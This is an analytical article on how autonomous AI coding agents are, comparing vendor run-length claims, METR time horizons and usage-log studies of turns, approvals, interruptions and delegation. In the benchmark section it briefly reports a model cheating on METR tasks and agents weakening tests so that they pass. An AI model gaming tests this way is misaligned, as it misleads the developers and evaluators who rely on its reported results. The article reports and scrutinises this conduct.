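The faster model did the same work with less help, but a vendor that advertises run length would have to report a drop from six hours to one and a half. Run length also includes time spent waiting. On the Bun project, Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed of the rented server, so a single slow search could block disk reads and writes for minutes. A faster disk would have shortened the run without changing the work.

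Human time is what METR, the outside evaluation group, measures with its time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is:

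chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 8 hours and b set to 1 for simplicity, the model would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and about 17% of forty-hour ones. The 50% figure is an average over tasks that can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

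METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people do, so a task at the limit of an eight-hour horizon might take an agent an hour or two.

The same model can therefore look very different when measured by announced run length and by time horizon. Claude Opus 4, with its seven-hour run, had a time horizon of about 1 hour 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a run of more than 30 hours, had one of 1 hour 53 minutes. The announced run length grew more than fourfold, while the horizon grew by about 40%. The vendors' claims could still be true, because a 50% horizon describes tasks with a fixed definition that a model completes about half the time, whereas a vendor can pick its best run on a task that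 suits the model.

Some of the difference arises because METR counts work as a long task only if it is coherent and can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems would be a one-hour task done a thousand times. Sumner estimates that the Bun port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, but by METR's rule it shouldn't count as a three-year task, because agents can divide up the translation of 1,448 files. Tracking down the last failing tests is closer to what METR means by a long task, since one repair can expose another problem, which makes the work harder to split up.

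Models have improved quickly on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

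The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

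Long tasks were also scarce until the November update. In January, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31 of 228. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just five took people 16 hours or longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

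Cheating can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed some of METR's tasks by cheating. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Agents can also cheat on long runs in ordinary use by weakening tests to make them pass. That is presumably why Sumner checked that Bun's tests were running before merging. It is also a good reason to ask who inspected the result of any record run.

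"Unattended" refers to time without human input, the quantity with the least published evidence. Agents work on METR's tasks without help from a person, but METR reports how hard the tasks are and doesn't report how long the agents took. Vendors' announcements give the clock time but indicate the lack of human input only with a word like "independently".

### Why a record gives no frequency

A record is the longest of many runs, and its length depends partly on how many runs there were. Suppose one run in 100,000 lasts more than seven hours. A company that tests a model 1,000 times probably won't see one. If its customers start ten million runs a day, it will see about a hundred a day and can pick the most impressive. The record can keep rising as more people use the product, even if the typical run stays the same. In Anthropic's usage logs, ordinary turns are far shorter than any run in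 its announcements.

Vendors also leave failed runs out of their announcements. A 30-hour run that makes no progress is as long as one that produces a working program, but vendors have no reason to publicise it. Unless they report the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether a seven-hour success is typical or a one-off.

The successes that companies publicise tend to come from work with a clear automatic check, and models are weaker on other work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents do in real jobs. Comparing time horizons at an 80% success rate, Naam found that benchmark-based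 estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

Those ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index of model ability, and critics objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction is believable, however, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A developer who reads about Bun and then leaves an agent alone overnight with a vague feature request will probably get a shorter run, or a long one that produces something other than what they wanted.

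## What vendors' usage logs show about turn length, approval and interruption

The February 2026 study by Anthropic covers millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. In Claude Code, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

### How long a turn lasts

A turn ends when Claude asks a question, so one task can contain several turns. Suppose the agent at the web shop works on the invoice bug for six minutes and then asks whether it may replace the date library. The developer answers no ten minutes later, and the agent works for another three minutes. The task then has one turn of six minutes and one of three, and the ten-minute wait counts toward neither.

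The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds during the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly steady too. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who makes 50 turns a day needs 20 working days to make a thousand, so a turn of more than 45 minutes would come about once a month. A 30-hour run of the kind vendors announce is 40 times as long as a 45-minute turn.

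Long turns make up a larger share of an agent's working time than of its turns. If 49 of a day's 50 turns last 45 seconds each and the other lasts 45 minutes, the short turns total about 37 minutes. The long turn then takes up more than half of the agent's working time, although the median turn is still 45 seconds.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. It suggests that heavy users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. That is plausible, but the published curve is a seven-day average, which would blur a jump, and users may switch to a new model at different times, which would blur it further.

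After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, and the study's current figure is about 42 minutes. Anthropic guesses that people switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays. It also notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the decline even if nobody changed their habits. If the newcomers made as many turns as the older users but never let one run past 20 minutes, the length exceeded by one in 1,000 of all turns would be the length exceeded by one in 500 of the older users' turns, which is shorter than their own one-in-1,000 figure.

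Other records also show that the typical turn is short and a few are very long. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from client companies in spring 2026, reports a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so one minute is the minimum, and its median roughly agrees with Anthropic's. The 99.9th percentile is harder to compare because it includes time when the agent was idle. Jellyfish looked at a small sample of the longest runs and found one that had lasted more than three hours, apparently because the agent was waiting for automated builds and tests or checking something every ten minutes with no output. Some of the difference from Anthropic's figure may also be real, since Jellyfish's data include a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7.

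Developers also wait for agents in ordinary sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their own work. The agent took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request. The median request needed two tool calls, while one in a hundred needed 113 or more. Tool calls that lasted over a minute were only 4% of all calls but took up 85% of tool time, so a slow test suite can make a modest request take much longer. In *SWE-chat* (2026), the public collection of agent sessions, the 99.9th percentile of turn length is 55 minutes.

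GitHub's Copilot has far more users, and its sessions are also mostly brief. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 million sessions from June 2026. The median session had three turns and lasted 4.2 minutes. The mean length was 62.6 minutes, about 15 times the median, so a company could report the average Copilot session as either four minutes or an hour.

### Approving less and interrupting more

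Anthropic also counted how often people let Claude act without asking and how often they stopped it, because turn length doesn't show what the user was doing. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

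People who trust the agent more also stop it more. A user who approves each action has less need to interrupt. Suppose the agent is about to edit the tax module. A new user refuses the permission prompt, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off sees the edit go by and presses Escape. Both have made the same correction, but only pressing Escape counts as an interruption.

Anthropic interprets the rising interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, since users have to check on the agent at least occasionally to stop it at a sensible moment. But the rate doesn't prove that experienced users supervise more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that they may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Their turns may also be longer. If they were twice as long as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per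 hour of agent work than the beginners' 5%.

The curves may also reflect differences between light and heavy users rather than changes in individuals. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the tool less and never reached 750 sessions.

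Anthropic published further approval figures in August 2026, when it was arguing for auto mode as the default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many were clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. At a 3% refusal rate, a user who saw five prompts per turn would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns, if refusals were independent.

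An experiment in the same article is better evidence that people stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had less to lose than a developer with a real database, so ordinary users may refuse more often. The decline over a session is still consistent with fading attention, and it means that users may be supervising very little even when a log shows many manual approvals.

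Many users had also reduced how often Claude had to ask for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, were broad enough to permit almost anything. A developer with such a rule sees few prompts even if the session doesn't count as fully automatic, so the February shares probably understate how often Claude worked without meaningful approval. Automatic approval is also a much weaker sign of trust since auto mode became the default, because users now get it without changing any settings.

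### When the agent stops itself

Claude also stops to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's February study, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted more often than Claude asked for clarification, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns compared with about 3%.

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

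| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
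| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions clearly supplied context or corrections. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over, which may well mean that the agent had done its job. An interruption rate of 9% therefore doesn't mean that Claude went wrong in 9% of turns. The left half of the table includes a good deal of steering that happened only because Claude asked, such as when it offers two approaches and the developer picks one.

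How often Claude asks clarifying questions depends on its training and on the product. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, and plan mode may make it stop more often. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so their frequency may have changed since August.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled. Claude itself judged both the difficulty and the success. This is some of the best evidence that people can step in less and still get better results, but these users work for the company that makes the model, and even they still intervened about three times in an average session.

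The fall in interventions per session and the rise in interruptions with experience can both be true. The first is measured per session and follows Anthropic's employees over time, while the second is measured per turn and compares users with different amounts of experience. If sessions have fewer but longer turns, interventions per session can fall while the share of interrupted turns rises.

### Who decides what to do and how to do it

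Interruption counts give a change of plan the same weight as a corrected file name. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) instead examines the content of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A Claude model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to Claude or to the user, which gave every session one percentage for planning and one for execution.

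In the invoice session, the developer might decide to fix the dates and keep the existing library, while Claude decides that the job is finished when the tests pass. The developer has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%. If Claude chooses the function, code, test and commands, and the developer only rules out changes to the tax module, the developer has made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

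On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and about 20% of execution decisions. The August approval figures fit this division of labour, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Users seem to care much more about what the agent plans to do than about each command it uses to do it.

The percentages depend on difficult judgements by the classifier. If Claude proposes a plan and the developer replies "fine", the classifier could attribute the decision to either of them. The shares also give every decision the same weight, so choosing a database could count as much as choosing a date format. And a decision the developer makes silently, such as reading a risky change and letting it stand, leaves nothing in the transcript to classify. The large gap between planning and execution is therefore more trustworthy than the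 exact 70% figure.

Anthropic also measured how much Claude did per prompt. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to an average of about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged over 100 actions per prompt. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

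In novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output from Claude, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The classifier rated each user's expertise in the task at hand by how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by spelling out the bookkeeping rules that a script must enforce.

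Much of that gap is associated with the kind of work people do. After controlling for task type and value, month, occupation and model family, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the controls.

The expertise rating is also partly circular, because the classifier counts precise directions and requests for verification as signs of expertise, and both tend to produce more actions. The prompt "Fix the invoices" might lead to five actions, while one that names the faulty function, forbids changes to the library and asks for checks on January 31 and February 29 could easily lead to twelve. The agent does more on its own after the second prompt, but the developer has also steered it more.

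The study excludes usage through software development kits, third-party editors and headless mode, in which someone runs a single prompt from the command line without a conversation. Anthropic says that much of this use comes from automated tools and pipelines, and that the non-interactive part is a substantial share of activity. The 70% and 20% therefore apply only to sessions where a person was there to make decisions. Agent runs that a script at the web shop starts every night wouldn't count, although they may involve the least steering.

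### Several agents at once

Logs from OpenAI and Cursor show another kind of autonomy that turn length doesn't measure. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), a group of OpenAI staff and outside economists, added up how long each person's Codex agents were active in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours. Because they added the time of agents running in parallel, the total at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

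As in Anthropic's June study, the totals exclude runs that aren't interactive. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses. The researchers removed longer gaps because these often mean the agent is paused or waiting for the user. An agent that waited 25 minutes for an answer mid-turn could therefore still count as active.

In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once. This was much less common outside the company, where about two thirds of users never ran two at once. Cursor reports a similar divide among its customers. In its most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

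A developer running five agents can read the output of only one at a time. If each agent works for ten minutes, much of the work goes unwatched, even though no turn lasts longer than ten minutes. Parallel work also makes agent time a poor measure of human time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool, but specifies in a footnote that these are hours in which Claude Code was running, not hours of hands-on work.

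People who hand over large tasks still tend to follow up on them. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long a skilled person would need to complete each request from users on personal plans. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour, which suggests that users start with the main job and then ask for smaller refinements.

Longer conversations also more often end in finished work. Cursor found that about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents, which run on remote servers, led to a pull request, compared with more than four fifths of those with 12 or more turns. Colleagues merged 67% of the pull requests from the shortest conversations and 59% from the longest. Multiplying these rates gives merged code in roughly 22% of single-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longest ones. The extra turns may not be the cause,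 since developers probably abandon hopeless tasks early and keep talking to an agent that is making progress.

### Human work that logs miss or invent

The largest gap in the usage logs is what users do between turns. Liu and colleagues describe agents that respond quickly and users who are then idle for minutes before the next message. "Idle" means only that the user sent nothing to the agent, so an idle user may be testing a website or making lunch.

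Users also watch agents without typing. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, found that participants turned their heads or clicked from session to session and waited for an activity indicator to stop. Some also checked log statistics or generated files. Participants sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer, so a long stretch without human input can include time when the agent was idle.

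Developers often review an agent's work in a different tool after the session ends. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions by GitHub's cloud agents, records what started each session. Pull request comments mentioning Copilot started 29.5% of sessions, and reviews started another 12.8%. A developer who comments "wrong file" on the agent's pull request can therefore start a new session, while the log of the first session shows a task finished without correction. Not all these comments and reviews concern the agent's own earlier work, but together they start over 40% of sessions, so a good deal of steering probably happens this way.

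Other errors make people look more involved than they were. Coding tools send the model reminders and other automatic text in the same format as the user's messages. In the Claude Code sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) collected, about a quarter of the "user" inputs came from the tool, so counting them all would overstate the number of human messages by about a third. A count can also miss human messages. When a developer types a message while the agent is working, Zhu and colleagues attribute the agent's next step to the tool result that arrives with the message. Jellyfish Research can't distinguish an interruption from a message that adds context.

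Jellyfish also reports that supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. It defines supervision as the share of the turn during which the user is active. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one, so long turns will usually look poorly supervised even if the user gives the same amount of direction.

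The least certain figures on human involvement come from Anthropic's API, where the company sees individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions. It had Claude judge from context whether a person was involved in each of nearly a million calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's researchers checked these judgments and found that Claude was nearly always right when it saw no human involvement, but sometimes saw a person where there was none. For instance, a customer's program might give Claude a message to moderate from a website visitor who isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

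## What counts as a fully delegated task

When people say a developer "fully delegated" a task, they may mean that the agent can act without approval, that nobody intervenes before it finishes, that it succeeds without help, or that nobody needs to check the result. Because these definitions differ, even a complete log of everything the developer typed wouldn't settle whether the task was fully delegated.

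Suppose the developer at the web shop turns on auto mode, asks the agent to fix the failing invoice test and leaves for a meeting. The agent finishes a correct repair nine minutes later, without needing approval or receiving any messages. But a bad repair could also have made the test pass, and customers use these invoices for their taxes. So although the agent worked alone, the developer still spends 15 minutes reading the diff and printing invoices for January 31 and February 29 before merging.

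| Meaning of "fully delegated" | When anyone can tell |
|---|---|
| The agent may act without approval | Before the work starts, from the settings |
| Nobody intervenes | When the agent stops, from the log |
| The agent succeeds without help | After a person or a test has examined the result |
| Nobody needs to check the result | After many similar tasks, from how often agents get them wrong and what the mistakes cost |

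The need for a check depends on the stakes as well as on the agent. Roughly, a developer can skip the check when:

chance of a mistake × cost of missing it < cost of checking

Suppose the agent gets 5% of such repairs wrong, and a bad batch of invoices takes 20 hours to put right. Skipping the check then costs an hour on average, so 15 minutes of reading is worth it. If the same agent writes a script that someone will run once and delete, a mistake might waste half an hour. Skipping the check then costs 90 seconds on average, and the developer may as well just run the script. The agent is equally reliable in both cases. (The rule assumes that a check catches every mistake, which is generous to the person checking.)

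An agent can also work alone for most of a task and still lack permission to finish it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) retells an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. This might count as full delegation by the number of interventions, but not by the agent's permissions.

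### What Anthropic's staff said they could hand over

The best-known figure on full delegation comes from Anthropic's own employees. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it.

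Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to "Estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". It offered five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. The lowest was 0 to 20%, so someone who could delegate nothing had to choose the same answer as someone who could delegate nearly a day's work each week.

The form also didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have meant tasks that need no verification, and others tasks that need only light oversight. The question was about what staff could delegate, which may be more than they did delegate. One engineer told the interviewers that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Another said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a job of less than ten minutes. Both may have been doing work by hand that Claude could have done alone.

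Staff were asked how much of all their work they could fully delegate. People sometimes miss this when they compare the two headline numbers, and conclude that staff could fully delegate at most a fifth of the work they did with Claude. An engineer who uses Claude for 60% of the job and could fully delegate 20% of the job could delegate a third of the Claude-assisted part. Because the reported share of respondents is only "more than half", nearly half could have given a higher answer.

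The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. About half of the respondents answered posts on internal Slack channels, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. The form's first question asks for the respondent's name, and Anthropic warns that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because they weren't anonymous. If anything, both biases should raise the delegation figure, so the low answers are more believable.

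In the interviews, staff said they delegated work that was dull, self-contained, low in stakes or easy to check, and kept the design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Such tasks suit delegation because checking them takes little effort, but they still need to be checked. Another employee sent "throwaway" debugging and research code straight to Claude, which is closer to the one-off script above.

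Checking an agent's work can also take expertise. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior colleague. A less experienced developer might have approved it. Some staff worried that delegating more would erode the skills they needed to catch such proposals, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision".

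The transcripts show Claude doing more between messages:

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest series of consecutive tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns (messages from the user) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task difficulty, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Anthropic summarises the first row as Claude Code now generally handling around 20 actions before it needs human input. That overstates it a little, because 21.2 is the average of only the longest series of actions in each transcript. The average of 4.1 human turns presumably includes the opening request, which leaves about three further messages. So even in August, the average session was not fully delegated in the sense that nobody intervened.

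These numbers are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other reports. Its February 2026 study reports 5.4 human interventions per session inside the company in August 2025, the same month. Interventions shouldn't outnumber messages, so the two studies must differ in which sessions they included or what they counted. Both show the same trend, which is safer to rely on than either study's exact figures.

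The survey is now old, from a time when the best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since published a different measure. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A supervised agent that does most of a task hasn't taken it over completely, so the 26% isn't an update of the survey result. It is also impossible to tell whether the two conflict, because the survey's lowest band includes both "under 1%" and 19%.

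### How often OpenAI's agents succeed without help

OpenAI measures something closer to what many people have in mind, namely how often an agent completes a task with no human intervention. The latest figures appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

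| Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems, August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models, August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

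The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how the company judged success. An agentic AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and decided whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. OpenAI then excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also recorded whether a task had involved any interventions. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the details may have changed.

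Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the success rate a lot. Suppose agents take on 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 have no clear outcome. Without the unclear tasks, the success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear tasks are probably not a random selection, because agents tend to do better on tasks with automatic tests, which are also easier to judge than vague tasks.

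The rates also depend on which messages the classifier counts as interventions. If it counts messages such as "looks good, continue", the agents will look less independent than they were.

A task still counts as a success without intervention if a researcher reads every line of the finished program and finds nothing wrong, because the check didn't help the agent. The tasks with a known outcome may often be the ones that somebody checked. A task can also be judged a success too early. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

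A task that an agent didn't complete unaided may still have succeeded. A summary line for Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, converts the 25% unaided success rate for serving code into agents that "fail 75%" of such tasks. But some of the 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents complete 20 of 100 tasks alone, and more than half of all successes involve help, then more than 40 of the 100 succeed.

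OpenAI's percentages are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, and researchers presumably keep many tasks that they expect an agent to get wrong. If a team has 100 tasks of two to four hours, gives 30 of them to agents, and the agents complete 46% of those unaided, the agents have done about 14% of the team's tasks of that length. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, so much of research work may barely count in the percentages.

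The rate can also rise when the agents haven't improved. Take OpenAI's two rates for particular kinds of work, 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, and imagine a team that hands over nothing else. If monitoring makes up one task in ten, the agents complete about 30% of the total unaided. If it makes up four in ten, they complete 47%, although they are no better at either job. (Monitoring may be an especially easy way to score well, since an agent that watches a healthy training run might only have to report that nothing went wrong.)

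The bias could also lower the success rate, because people who see agents improve may give them harder work. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. Still, a shift in the choice of tasks would have to be large to double one rate and nearly triple the other in seven months on its own. METR's time horizons also grew quickly in 2026, on tasks that METR picked, so much of OpenAI's increase is probably a real improvement.

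A 46% success rate is far too low for anyone to stop checking the work. Naam's ratios imply, roughly, that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, so one result in five would still be wrong or need help. But The Rundown AI reports that agents do an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, which is more than anyone could check closely. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop", so they were evidently reading at least some of the output.

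### Why a single instruction doesn't show that nobody checked

In its Economic Index reports, Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. A classifier labels a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. Conversations in which the user collaborates more closely count as augmentation.

Automated conversations are either directive or feedback loops. In a directive conversation, the user gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, and Claude carries it out. In a feedback loop, the user reads the result and asks for changes, for example by having Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. A developer who rejects three attempts at the invoice bug, each time with a short message about what is still wrong, could therefore well fall into the same category as one who asked once and left. This makes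 the automated share a poor estimate of full delegation, at least if full delegation means that nobody intervenes.

The mid-2026 edition of the Index compares Claude Code with Anthropic's chat products mainly by rating, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. It doesn't give a separate directive share for coding. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.53 points higher when the output was a script or a piece of code. About two thirds of the average difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. The difference shrank to 0.26 points among conversations that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, so both the product and the model seem to affect how people delegate.

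This rating measures how much a task leaves Claude to decide, so it doesn't measure full delegation either. A translation that the user requests in one instruction and never checks still scores low, because the original text largely determines the answer. Building a website scores high because Claude has to choose the layout, the colours and much else, even if the user then spends a day going through every page.

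Anthropic asked users more directly in a survey linked to their usage records. About 9,700 people, roughly 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The lowest answer was "almost none", an option that Anthropic's staff didn't have a year earlier. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% of users chose 30 to 60% of tasks, 14% chose 60 to 90%, and about 4% chose their entire job. Those results don't support the headline, because about half of users chose an answer of 30% or more, and only 18% chose one that was entirely above half.

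People whose sessions were more automated gave higher estimates. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned what Claude can do by handing over whole tasks, or may have handed them over because they already believed Claude was capable. Like the staff survey, the question doesn't specify whether someone still needs to check a task that AI does "entirely on its own".

A transcript can't show whether a task was fully delegated, because it leaves out what the user does after the conversation ends. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products. Many users presumably read the post before publishing it and rewrote a sentence or two in another program. The transcript of the nine-minute invoice repair also contains a single request, whether the developer spent 15 minutes checking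 the result or merged it unread.

How people use AI output suggests that they usually look at it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of workers in general rather than developers, found that they used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. They used 6% without any change, though they may have made some of the revisions through the AI tool.

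## What researchers see and hear when professional developers use agents

A researcher watching a developer's screen can see things that a transcript leaves out, such as the developer reading a diff or testing a new page by hand. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. Park and colleagues watched 19. Two other teams relied on what developers told them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203.

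| Study | When | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July to August 2025 | 17 people who used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft | One-hour interview |
| Huang and colleagues | August to October 2025 | 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience; 99 others with 3 to 41 years | 45 minutes of work on a video call, then a 30-minute interview; separate survey |
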